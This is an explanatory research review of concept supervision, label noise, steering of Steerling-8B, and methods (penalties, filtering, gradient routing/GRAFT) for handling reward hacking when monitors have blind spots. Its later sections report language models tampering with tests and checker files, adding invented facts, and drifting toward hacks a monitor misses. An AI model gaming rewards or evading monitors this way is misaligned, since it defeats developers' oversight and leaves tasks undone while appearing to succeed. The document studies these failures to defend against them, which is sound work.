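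| Labels flipped | CUB: species accuracy | CUB: concept accuracy | CUB: species accuracy, all concepts corrected | AwA2: species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 91.6% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 53.1% | 41.9% |

Even 10% noise cost 16.6 percentage points on CUB. Flipping the species labels as well did little further damage.

A concept accuracy of 85.4% means about 16 wrong concepts per photograph, compared with 4 under clean labels. The mistakes were concentrated in the most vulnerable 23% of concepts, which the model got right only 40% of the time at 40% noise, compared with 99% for the rest. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most to the prediction were all in this vulnerable group.

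The noise was random, so the unevenness must come from the concepts. Rarity is a likely cause. If a concept is present in 2% of photographs and 40% of labels are flipped, about 40% of photographs will be labeled as having the concept, and only about 3% of those labels will be correct. In Natarajan and colleagues' theory, enough data can overcome random errors, but CUB has fewer than 12,000 photographs. Concepts that matter for safety are usually rare too.

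The drop to 4% is partly due to a weakness of the original design. Three of the newer variants that Park and colleagues tested kept 54% to 56% accuracy at 40% noise. One of them, the concept embedding model, represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single value. The list may preserve accuracy by carrying information that the concept's name doesn't cover.

### How much do the remedies recover?

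Park and colleagues' first remedy is sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for parameters w whose loss L stays low when they change slightly, by minimizing the largest value of L(w + ε) over all small changes ε. At 20% noise on CUB, this raised accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%, recovering 16% of the accuracy lost to noise. But it raised accuracy even more with clean labels, from 74.3% to 79.0%, so it improved the model generally without making it less sensitive to noise. On AwA2 it did reduce the sensitivity, and 20% noise lowered accuracy by 2.0 points instead of 4.1.

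The second remedy is to have a person correct the concepts the model is least certain about. At 20% noise, ten such corrections per photograph raised the plain model's accuracy to 82.0%, compared with 62.1% for ten random corrections. At 40% noise, accuracy reached only 12.4% with both remedies together. Hand correction also has to be repeated for every new input, which is impractical for a language model answering millions of questions.

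Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, changed the loss instead. Their method, concept preference optimization (CPO), draws a guess c′ from the model's current predictions and trains the model to prefer the label c to the guess. In its simplest form the loss is

−log σ( log π(c | x) − log π(c′ | x) ),

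where π(c | x) is the probability the model gives to c and σ is the logistic function. If the guess matches the label, the model doesn't change. On average, a label to which the model gives probability p produces a push of (1 − p)², compared with 1 − p for the ordinary loss. At p = 0.9 the push falls from 0.1 to 0.01, so the model mostly stops reinforcing labels it already agrees with. At p = 0.1 it falls only from 0.9 to 0.81.

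Penaloza and colleagues prove that label noise changes CPO's gradient less than it changes the ordinary gradient. But the proof compares absolute sizes, and CPO also makes smaller updates for correct labels, so the experiments are better evidence of how well CPO tolerates noise. In one test on CUB, the researchers flipped more labels where the original annotators had been less confident, from 10% of the most confident labels to 40% of the least confident.

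| | Species accuracy, original labels | Species accuracy, noisy labels | Concept AUC, original labels | Concept AUC, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 75.3% | 73.3% | 0.937 | 0.876 |
| CPO | 80.0% | 79.3% | 0.952 | 0.913 |

A model trained with CPO on noisy labels identified species better than one trained with the ordinary loss on the original labels. CPO also recovered about 60% of the concept AUC that the ordinary model lost to label noise. Human corrections remained useful with CPO, except at the highest noise rates.

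The ordinary model lost only 2 points of accuracy here, far less than in Park and colleagues' tests. Penaloza and colleagues trained f and g jointly and kept the species labels correct, so the model could have learned to pass species information through the concept units regardless of the concept labels. The drop in concept AUC fits this explanation. A developer who wants to monitor or switch off a concept needs the unit to match its name, and high accuracy on the final task does not guarantee that.

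A model's concept units can fail to represent the concepts they are named after, even without added label noise. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept predictions back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in it. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that correcting concepts on SkinCon, a dataset of skin conditions, increased the average error of jointly trained models. A likely reason is that those models relied on extra information in the exact concept values, which is lost when a person replaces them with a yes or no.

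### Letting a machine write the labels

A vision-language model can label the concepts in images without human annotators. A chatbot first proposes a list of concepts, and the vision-language model judges which are present in each image. According to *Concepts Worth Having* (2026), concepts learned this way can be substantially less accurate than those learned from ordinary concept labels.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) tests a very simple concept, redness. Three vision-language models compared pairs of images that differed in how red they were. A model with a correct concept of red would always pick the redder image, but these models sometimes did not. Such errors may be systematic, which would make them harder to remove than random ones. Giving the models an ordered set of reference examples could restore the correct order without retraining.

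### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

The largest test of concept supervision in language models is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they labeled its training data almost entirely by machine:

1. A 24-billion-parameter language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages.
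2. An algorithm grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters. A language model discarded incoherent clusters, named the others and merged duplicates.
3. A 0.6-billion-parameter classifier learned the resulting concepts from 2.3 million passages, then labeled about 11 billion.

The final list of 33,732 labels includes 80 or so for tone and only eight for categories relevant to alignment.

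A language model judge rated how relevant the assigned concepts were to their passages, on a scale from 1 to 5. The labels used to train the classifier averaged 3.50, and the classifier's own labels averaged 2.94. Madsen and colleagues counted a score of 2 as a success, meaning the concept was at least minimally present. These ratings cover only concepts that the classifier assigned, so they don't measure how many it missed.

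Steerling-8B splits the hidden state h, the list of numbers from which it predicts a word, into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

Here k̂ is the contribution of the named concepts, û is the contribution of about 101,000 unnamed units, and ε is whatever remains. Labels apply to whole passages, so training combines a concept's activations kₜ at the masked tokens t, the ones the model has to predict, into one probability:

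k = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ).

One strongly active token is enough to bring k close to 1. The concept loss is −[y log k + (1 − y) log(1 − k)], where y is 1 if the passage has the label.

### What happens to an unlabeled passage?

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* states that a missing label means "unknown" rather than "absent". But the published concept loss still penalizes the model for activating a concept when y = 0.

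If the classifier misses a passage about virology, the concept loss pushes the virology unit toward zero on that passage. A second loss trains the unnamed units to reproduce h minus the contributions of the labeled concepts, so they must also represent the virology content. Missed labels would therefore move material out of the one unit that a developer knows to switch off, though a third loss, which discourages overlap between the named and unnamed parts, may limit this effect. In gradient routing, by contrast, unlabeled examples can still update the reserved parameters.

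Madsen and colleagues varied model size and the amount of data but not the concept library, so the size of this effect in language models is unknown. The image experiments suggest that it could be serious, but they used far less data.

### Do the units mean what their names say?

Madsen and colleagues checked the concept names with a small human study. Nine people saw lists of words typical of passages with a given label, but not the label's name. They found a recognizable concept in 55% of cases and rated 17% incoherent. In a second round covering 34 concepts, people scored how well different names fit the words. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants.

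The study's test of the names against labeled text did not cover the units in the trained model. For those, a language model judged how well each name matched the words that its unit made most likely, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5. Small-scale experiments suggest that the match improves with more training data, but an average over randomly chosen concepts is weak evidence about the eight most relevant to alignment.

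Most of the named units may also have little effect on the model's predictions. *The Standard Interpretable Model* found that Steerling-8B's predictions depend almost entirely on about 500 concepts. Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module accounts for 87.6% of the model's output scores, but that figure includes the unnamed units.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, took their concepts from another model's sparse autoencoder, whose features come without human labels. A language model judged the features' quality, and the researchers grouped 7,208 of them into 844 units. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model that receives these units through a separate input, which ordinary text cannot change. The units gave strong control over the model's output, even against prompts designed to counteract them.

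However, the units' descriptions were a poor guide to using them. Castillo and colleagues picked units whose descriptions matched a desired behavior and compared the result with settings fitted to labeled text. The two had a cosine similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. A correction learned from labeled examples of other concepts raised it to 0.41. Choosing units by description avoids labeling each behavior, but it worked poorly here without that correction.

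### Does switching a concept on or off work?

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents controlling a model through its concepts as a replacement for thousands of safety training examples. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the company describes suppressing concepts to stop the model from giving instructions for explosives.

Madsen and colleagues' own tests gave more mixed results. After pretraining, about a third of concepts, mostly less frequent ones, never became active however strongly the researchers pushed them. On 72 random concepts, steering expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but the text was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). A later stage of training raised the steering scores to 1.25 for concept expression and 1.06 for text quality. That stage included training on 400 million tokens, each with a concept label, repeated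 four times. Labels for whole passages had evidently been too coarse for reliable control.

An outside test found no benefit from steering. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling-8B descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care. For each case, they changed the 20 concepts whose activity best separated detected emergencies from missed ones. In the cases written by physicians, the best of the fixed settings led the model to detect 17 of the 85 emergencies it had missed, but to miss 25 of the 47 it had detected. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 detections, and the difference was not statistically significant.

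The test is weak evidence about the names, because Basu and colleagues chose concepts by how active they were. They also describe all 33,732 concepts as medical, although only 8% of the library falls under medicine. They overwrote concept values directly, while Madsen and colleagues steer by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state in earlier layers.

Neither kind of steering removes knowledge from the weights, so anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave the suppression out. Permanently deleting the unit may not help either, because Steerling-8B defines ε as the part of h that the named and unnamed concepts don't account for. If the model recalculates ε after the deletion, the three parts still add up to h, and the prediction stays the same.

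## What happens when the labeler always misses the same kind of case?

Most experiments so far corrupted labels at random. Real labelers tend to keep missing the same kind of case, and this does the most harm in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training examples.

A pretraining corpus doesn't change as the model learns, but in reinforcement learning the model makes more of the kinds of attempt that an automatic check rewards. These checks are imperfect, so models also learn reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing what the developer wanted. For example, a model might tamper with a program's tests instead of fixing the program. Developers can penalize attempts that a monitor flags as hacks.

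Suppose a model hacks on 10 of every 100 attempts, nine times in a way the monitor catches and once in a way it always misses. The monitor's recall is then 90%. Penalties make the first kind of hack rarer, but the second still earns full reward and becomes more common. If the model ends up using only the second kind, recall falls to zero even though the monitor hasn't changed.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

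Random errors do much less damage. Suppose the check accepts a share a of bad attempts and rejects a share b of good ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains that the difference in average reward between good and bad attempts is then multiplied by 1 − a − b. The same factor appears in Natarajan and colleagues' formula for noisy labels. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, good attempts still earn more on average, by 0.7 instead of 1, so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction.

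One model in the survey scored 72.0% on a math benchmark after experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of its training questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong.

This reasoning assumes that errors depend only on whether the attempt is good. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, dropped that assumption by adding errors to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Random errors delayed learning but barely affected final accuracy. A checker that consistently rejected correct answers in one format also caused only a delay, because the model learned to use another format.

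Consistently accepting wrong answers was worse. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, and accuracy stopped improving. When the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word, final accuracy was 64.3% with one word and 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. The second word had led the model into a bad way of solving the problems.

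These outcomes depended more on how often the model already triggered the checker's error, and how much extra reward it gained by doing so, than on the checker's initial error rate, which did not predict them. One error pattern caused a collapse, while a variant with a strictly higher error rate caused only a plateau.

A persistent error does less harm if the model can't control when it occurs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies errors tied to particular tasks in a test suite that developers already use. Gupta and Joshi report that in one case with leaky program tests, the training reward rose about 8 points too much, but performance on other problems hardly changed.

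### Why accuracy before training is a poor guide

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found the same difference between random and consistent errors in monitors. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model earn full reward without solving them. They compared real monitors with simulated ones, whose labels were correct except for random flips. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training.

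With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, a hack earned 0.8 points on average after penalties, less than the average of about 1.25 for an honest attempt. But a hack of a kind that the monitor never flagged would earn the full 3.5 points every time.

Four language models used as monitors had similar accuracy on a fixed test set, but they performed differently in training. By the end, the model being trained solved 19.4% of the problems with one monitor and 12.7% with another. Using several monitors may not help much if they share weaknesses. In three runs, accuracy dropped by 43% for the monitor used in training and by 30% to 34% for three monitors not used in training, on the same attempts.

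Wong and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained the model to write biographies, where the hack was to add invented facts. A probe, a classifier that uses a model's internal activations, caught 68% of the cases in its own training data but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during reinforcement learning.

### Two goals and a visible label

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a simple version of this problem. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid with two goal squares, Diamond and Ghost, placed at random. The developer wants it to go to Diamond and avoid Ghost. Each goal has a fixed probability of being labeled in each episode. If the agent reaches an unlabeled goal, the training procedure records only that it reached one of the two. The agent's input shows which goals are labeled, so it can learn to behave differently when labels are missing.

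The researchers compared three ways of using the labels:

| Where the episode ends | Naive training | Filtering | Gradient routing (expert updated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Diamond | +1 | +1 | +1 (Diamond) |
| Labeled Ghost | −1 | −1 | +1 (Ghost) |
| Either goal, unlabeled | +1 | Discarded | +1 (both) |
| Neither goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The routed network has two experts, which are separate subnetworks, and a gate that sets how much each contributes. Labeled episodes also train the gate to select the matching expert. After training, the researchers set the gate to use only the Diamond expert, so the Ghost expert no longer contributes.

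With 1% of the goals labeled, routing achieved a nontrivial score and beat both alternatives. With 5% labeled, it did about as well as the alternatives did with 30%.

Naive training failed because the agent learned what its reward encouraged. It avoided Ghost when Ghost was labeled, but went there when Ghost was unlabeled and closer than Diamond. Filtering failed because it kept or dropped each episode based on where the agent had gone, and an agent that walked to an unlabeled Ghost got no correction. With fewer than 40% of the goals labeled, the agent never learned to go reliably to Diamond, however long it trained.

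A control experiment shows that the missing labels did more harm because they were not random. The researchers gave another filter the outcome of every episode and had it keep a random share equal to the labeling rate. The agent trained this way did learn to go to Diamond.

With 10% of goals labeled, this idealized filter needed three to four times as many steps as routing to reach the same score early in training. But its final score was about 0.2 higher, because the routed agent still walked into Ghost when Ghost lay on the shortest path to Diamond.

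This is a toy problem, and deleting part of a larger network may be harder. The remaining part may have to handle situations that the deleted part used to handle. Cloud and colleagues point out that retraining the remaining part afterward could also bring the unwanted behavior back.

### Routing flagged attempts in a language model

Ward and colleagues deal with this by training the part they will keep to work on its own from the start. Their method, gradient routing adapter fine-tuning (GRAFT), has five steps:

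1. Freeze the pretrained model and add two small sets of neurons to every feed-forward layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter.
2. Run the model with both adapters on the training tasks, and score its attempts with the ordinary reward.
3. Run the monitor on the attempts. Unflagged attempts update both adapters, and flagged ones update only the forget adapter.
4. Alongside this, train the model with only the retain adapter on "anchor" tasks, which offer no opportunity to hack.
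5. After training, delete the forget adapter.

The monitor determines which parameters an attempt updates but never changes the attempt's reward. An undetected hack therefore gets no more reward than a detected one, so the reward doesn't push the model to switch to hacks that the monitor misses.

Two details of GRAFT keep the monitor from affecting the reward indirectly or destabilizing training. First, flagged attempts update the forget adapter at double strength, because otherwise the combined model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones. Second, training compares each attempt's reward with an average, which GRAFT takes over the unflagged attempts only. Suppose two flagged hacks earn 1 point each, an unflagged success earns 1 and an unflagged failure earns 0. The unflagged average is 0.5, so the two unflagged attempts score +0.5 and −0.5. Averaging all four would give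 0.75 and scores of +0.25 and −0.75, a net push away from the retain adapter's current behavior.

### Results with an 8-billion-parameter model

The main test used Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles. The model could cheat in three ways by tampering with the files that defined and checked the puzzle. The monitor detected every instance of one type of cheating and none of the other two.

When the researchers penalized flagged attempts, the detectable hack disappeared, but the model used an undetectable one on about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. With GRAFT, the model used the detectable hack on up to 38% of attempts during training, and the undetectable ones never became common. Deleting the forget adapter cut hacking of all kinds to 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. In a version with no way to cheat, the model's solve rate was also about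 16 percentage points higher than the original model's. A control model with both adapters but no routing still hacked on about 22% of attempts after the deletion.

The monitor's blind spot would also have misled a developer choosing between models. Apart from the GRAFT models, the model that best combined high reward with few flagged hacks was a penalized one, and it actually hacked on 28% of attempts.

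GRAFT's advantage was smaller when only half of the puzzles allowed cheating. In that setting, inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model to cheat during training and remove the instruction afterward, did equally well. It also needs no monitor during training, although the researchers had used one to choose the prompt.

### Six small environments

Ward and colleagues also trained a 135-million-parameter model in six simple environments, each with a loophole, and the monitor detected only some exploits of it. In one environment, the model answered questions about objects and earned a bonus for adding any of four filler words. The monitor detected three of the four.

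Both penalties and filtering nearly eliminated detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones. Filtering doesn't penalize any hacks, but it still favors undetectable ones because they are the only hacks the model learns from. GRAFT had the lowest hacking rates of the methods tested and still improved on the original model at the intended tasks.

The monitor still affected part of the reward in these tests. The team had trouble designing suitable anchor tasks for such a small model, so they used the training tasks themselves and penalized flagged attempts in the anchor steps, which made up a fifth of the attempts. Without these steps, the model's performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two environments and below the original model's in a third.

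The researchers then made the monitor miss some detectable hacks at random. At every level of recall, down to 10% of the detectable hacks, GRAFT led to less hacking than penalties did, but it often did worse on the intended task.

### A coding agent with 20% recall

The largest test used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a fixed set of examples. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on records of AI agents working through programming tasks. Half of the records contained reward hacking. The researchers labeled 20% of these hacking records, or 10% of the full dataset. About 44% of the remaining, unlabeled records also contained hacking.

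The models were tested on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt telling them to cheat. With the prompt, the GRAFT model never hacked, while the original model and a model trained with a perfect filter that removed every hacking record each hacked on about 30% of tasks. The GRAFT model also solved as many tasks correctly as the perfectly filtered one. Without routing, deleting an adapter left a model that hacked on about 80% of tasks when told to cheat.

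Without the prompt, models trained with most methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, which left little room to compare the methods. Training both adapters without routing produced more correct solutions than GRAFT did. The researchers note that refusing to cheat when told to may not be desirable, so the result with the prompt is mainly evidence that GRAFT can suppress a behavior thoroughly.

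This test provides little evidence about labelers who always miss the same kind of hack, because the researchers chose the labeled records at random and the labels therefore covered every common kind. They also trained each model only once, and with 99 tasks the margins of error are large.

### When GRAFT fails

GRAFT can't help if the model stops attempting the task honestly. In one version of a number-sorting environment, the model tried to hack on every prompt, even where hacking earned nothing. This left no honest attempts for training to reinforce, and GRAFT could not restore them because it leaves the reward unchanged. Penalties did slightly better because they made honest sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

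GRAFT can also delete useful skills, as GRAM can when its modules are too large, because unflagged attempts update both adapters.

For a labeler that always misses the same kind of case, the most serious failure came when Ward and colleagues changed which hacks the monitor missed. They had tuned the small environments so that a model trained without intervention would settle on a detectable hack. When they swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks, GRAFT still removed hacking in two environments, but in a third the model hacked at a rate of about 60%.

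In that third environment, the swapped monitor could detect only 19% of the hacks the model produced before training, compared with 41% and 67% in the other two. That low share can't be the whole explanation, because it was also only 20% in the filler-word environment, where GRAFT worked. The kind of hack that training makes common probably matters more. If the model would naturally settle on a hack that the monitor misses, few flagged attempts are left to train the forget adapter.

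### Three possible explanations

Undetected hacks earn full reward and update both adapters, so the retain adapter could learn them too. How much it learns depends on how many undetected hacks occur, how strongly each one changes the model, and what share of the change goes to the retain adapter. Ward and colleagues offer an explanation based on each factor.

One possible explanation is that the model produces fewer undetected hacks, because a model that already earns full reward from a detected hack has less to gain from finding another. This fits the puzzle experiment, where undetectable hacks never became common. It can't explain the coding-agent result, because the training examples were fixed in advance, or the results in some of the small environments, where the model produced undetected hacks throughout training.

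The forget adapter may make hacks of every kind more likely while it is switched on. The model would then give an undetected hack a high probability, so training on it would produce only small updates. The researchers tested a related method that trains the forget adapter on labeled hacks first, freezes it, and then trains the retain adapter on everything else. GRAFT did better than this method in the coding-agent test, which suggests that the explanation is incomplete.

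One possible mechanism is absorption. The forget adapter may already contain features that are useful for hacking, so an undetected hack strengthens those features instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter. The evidence for this is weak. Shilov and colleagues found that gradients from the two kinds of data separated clearly between the reserved parameters and the rest, but exploratory tests with GRAFT did not show a strong separation.

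Some separation may be possible without labels. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a 2026 blog post, describes using artificial pairs of honest and hacking examples to start two adapters in different states, so that the gradients separate by themselves. This suppressed about 63% of hacking, while methods that use labeled examples suppressed nearly all of it.

### Penalize, filter or route?

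Penalties are the best way to use a monitor whose errors the model can't predict. Unlike filtering and routing, they also change which behavior is rewarded, so they are the better choice when hacking has displaced honest attempts. Their strength is hard to set, though. Wong and colleagues found that weak or infrequent penalties had no effect on hacking. Stronger ones suppressed it more often but increased the pressure on the model to change whatever the monitor responded to. With the strongest penalties, which were proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that produced only wrong answers.

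Penalties can still work if the monitor is good enough. In the biography task, using a stronger language model as the monitor, lowering its threshold for flagging, and making the tasks easier together cut hacking by 86 percentage points, whereas the original monitor had not reduced it. Easier tasks can help even without a monitor, because honest attempts succeed more often. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in every run on hard programming problems, compared with 60% of runs on easier ones.

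Filtering out flagged attempts gives the model less information about the monitor than penalizing them does. When Wong and colleagues filtered, the model's internal activations no longer shifted in ways that made their probes less accurate. But the model still learned hacks that the probes had missed from the start, and filtering didn't help when the monitor was a language model. Filtering is therefore most useful when the monitor misses few kinds of hack, or when the training data is fixed and can't shift toward what the monitor misses. Even fixed data can contain harmful examples that a filter consistently misses. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a small research model misaligned.

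Routing is the best use of a monitor that consistently misses one kind of hack but catches plenty of similar ones. It also requires enough honest attempts to learn from, and usually some anchor tasks. Its main drawback is often worse performance on the intended task. Ward and colleagues suggest that developers with several monitors use some for penalties and others for routing.

No experiment has yet compared all three methods using a realistic monitor. Ward and colleagues used simple rules with known blind spots as monitors. They deliberately chose environments where penalties fail and did not measure how often this happens in practice. Wong and colleagues used language models and probes as monitors but did not test routing.

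## Do interventions spread from labeled examples to unlabeled neighbors?

Intervening on labeled examples can change what a model keeps from unlabeled ones. GRAFT removed many hacks that its monitor never flagged, and SGTM removed most of the Spanish that a model could have learned from unlabeled stories. How far this effect spreads depends on how the unlabeled examples differ from the labeled ones.

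### A random remainder, a neighbor or a blind spot

Interventions spread most easily when experimenters start with correct labels and hide some at random, because the labeled and unlabeled examples are then alike. Spreading is harder when the unlabeled material is related to the labeled examples but different from them, such as text about Texas when only the word "California" is labeled. The hardest case is a blind spot, where the labeler always misses one kind of example.

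| Unlabeled examples | Tests of gradient routing | Did the effect reach them? |
|---|---|---|
| Random remainder | Stories about trees, Spanish stories, dual-use papers, coding-agent records | Yes, in all four |
| Related but different | The word "California", 20 virology terms | Partly |
| Blind spot | Two goals on a grid, hacks outside a monitor's rules | Usually, but hacking stayed at about 60% in one test |

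The grid belongs only partly in the last row because goals were labeled at random, although the agent could see which ones had labels.

Most of the evidence therefore concerns the easiest case. The unlearning evidence does too, because the 30 articles that were enough to suppress a subject came from a random sample.

### Absorption in three steps

Cloud and colleagues explain the spread with a hypothesis they call absorption:

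1. Routing a limited set of examples to one part of the network creates features there that are useful for a broader task.
2. Those features also contribute to predictions on related examples that nobody routed, which reduces the model's errors on them.
3. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network does not learn the same features.

A small calculation shows how the last two steps could work. Let a be the share of the forget ability held by the reserved parameters, and b the share held by the rest of the network. Full ability is a + b = 1. Each example raises the parameters it may update in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − a − b. Labeled forget examples raise only a, and unlabeled ones raise both. If a share u of the forget examples is unlabeled, b grows u times as fast as a, and learning ends with

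b = u / (1 + u).

With 20% of the examples unlabeled, a sixth of the ability remains after the developer deletes the reserved part. A filtered model has no reserved part, so b keeps rising toward 1, though more slowly because the model trains on fewer examples.

The calculation drastically simplifies by treating a whole subject as one skill, but it shows that absorption doesn't require unlabeled examples to update the reserved parameters more than the others. Here they update both equally, and most of the ability still ends up in the reserved parameters because most of the learning comes from labeled examples.

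### Routing one word

An experiment with a single word supports the first step. Cloud and colleagues pretrained a 20-layer, 303-million-parameter model on educational web text. Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and the model uses the final list to score every possible next token. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient to every number on the list except the first, from layer 6 to layer 18.

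The researchers then ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token's score was tied to that first number. Forms of "California" ranked highest, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona, Sacramento and "Los". They had not routed any of these other names. Adding a constant to the first number while the model was writing steered the model toward California.

So a very narrow label produced a broader feature. However, a ranking doesn't show how much of the model's knowledge of Texas depends on that one number. The rest of the list could hold nearly all of it, so the experiment provides little evidence about the third step.

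Other evidence on how broadly interventions spread is mixed. Ward and colleagues found that what GRAFT's forget adapter had learned sometimes carried over to other types of reward hacking in other environments. But when Roland and colleagues deleted a GRAM module, loss rose mainly on a small set of tokens specific to the module's subject.

### Routing 20 virology terms

In a second experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 700-million-parameter model and routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA", "vaccine" and "cell", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those neurons and repaired the model with 32 steps of fine-tuning on general text. They then retrained it for 20 steps on two of the WMDP biology papers and recorded the lowest loss it reached on other papers from the set. The table shows how much the loss rose compared with the original model.

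| | Right after deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology text | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Virology text, leaving out the 20 tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

A rise of 0.171 in loss means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 16% lower than before, compared with 3% lower on general text. Leaving the routed tokens out of the measurement hardly changed the result, so the deletion did more than make those 20 words less likely.

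The first column is less encouraging because, right after the deletion, the damage was greater on general text than on virology text. The damage became greater on virology text only after a repair that used general text. That repair would probably help general text most regardless of what the deleted neurons had stored, so some of the final gap may come from the repair.

The test also mostly measures spread to words near routed ones, because routed words like "virus" and "cell" occur throughout virology papers. A document that describes a pathogen without using any of the 20 terms would be a harder test.

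### Modules that never run together

In the second step, the reserved part has to contribute to predictions on unlabeled examples. ERA, SGTM and GRAM allow this, but DEMix, the older method that Cloud and colleagues compared with ERA, does not. DEMix gives each layer two feed-forward networks, one for forget data and one for retain data, and runs only one of them on each example, so an unlabeled forget story passes through the retain network alone.

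In the calculation above, the error on such a story would be 1 − b instead of 1 − a − b. The forget network cannot reduce this error, so b rises to 1, as it does with filtering.

DEMix did even worse than this suggests, because deleting its forget network made the model better at forget stories whenever any labels were missing. The forget network had learned only from the labeled forget stories, while the retain network had learned from the unlabeled ones and the much larger retain set.

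This fits the absorption hypothesis, but the two methods differ in other ways. ERA trained its original neurons against the words most typical of forget stories, which DEMix did not do. DEMix's forget network also had to learn ordinary English from a small number of stories. Roland and colleagues cite the same weakness to explain why DEMix does badly when one kind of data is rare. The comparison therefore can't show that running the modules together caused the difference in results.

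### Where the updates go

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They took an SGTM model trained on fully labeled English and Spanish stories and gave it new stories without masking, as if they were unlabeled. For each story, they measured the relative size of the gradient, |∇θ| / |θ|, in the reserved parameters and in the other parameters.

Spanish stories mainly updated the reserved parameters, and did so much more strongly than English stories, which mainly updated the other parameters. Shilov and colleagues regard this as evidence that absorption happens in practice.

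The separation was much weaker in the parameters that a developer would keep, which Spanish stories changed almost as much as English ones did. This is hard to reconcile with how little Spanish remained after deletion in the runs with missing labels. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of an update matters as well as its size. For example, a Spanish story might change the shared parameters in a way that encodes something about plots that the model also learns from English stories.

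The measure may also make the separation look stronger than it is. The reserved part has 1/32 of the attention heads and neurons in each block. If individual parameters are about the same size everywhere, |θ| is about √31, or 5.6, times as large for the rest of the block. Equal relative updates would then mean an absolute change 5.6 times as large in the part the developer keeps.

The timing of the test also matters, because the model had already trained with perfect labels and its reserved parameters had specialized in Spanish. When labels are missing during training, unlabeled Spanish appears from the first step, before any parameters have specialized to absorb it.

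The lack of a strong separation in the tests with GRAFT counts against only one version of the hypothesis, because researchers use "absorption" for two different effects. In Cloud and colleagues' second step, the model makes smaller errors on unlabeled examples, which shrinks the update to every parameter. Ward and colleagues call this effect inoculation and use "absorption" to mean that a smaller *share* of each update goes to the parameters the developer keeps.

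Comparing gradients between the two parts tests only the second effect. GRAFT could therefore work through smaller errors even if its gradients don't separate, although the results with a frozen forget adapter suggest that smaller errors are not the whole explanation. Absorption remains an untested explanation for GRAM.

### Learning removed knowledge from permitted data

Spread can also work against the developer, because a model may learn part of a removed subject from data the developer was right to keep. Cloud and colleagues call such capabilities entangled. General biology, for example, includes much of what a weapons maker would need to know.

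A simple form of this appeared in an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (a code) and then reconstructs it. When trained on only five of the ten handwritten digits, it produced codes from which the other five could also be reconstructed accurately, probably because all digits consist of similar strokes. Gradient routing could confine each set of digits to its own half of the code, but only with a heavy penalty on large code values, and the split was visibly clean only under specific settings.

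A language model can also infer a fact that no training document states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris. Such inference was unreliable, especially in smaller models, but perfect labels would not prevent it, because a filter for documents that identify the city would find nothing to remove.

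### Evo 2 and the viruses it never saw

Labels for genome models' training data are nearly exact, because public databases record which organism a sequence comes from. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that Evo 2 was trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, but not on viruses that infect eukaryotes. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that prompts for human viruses produced only random DNA.

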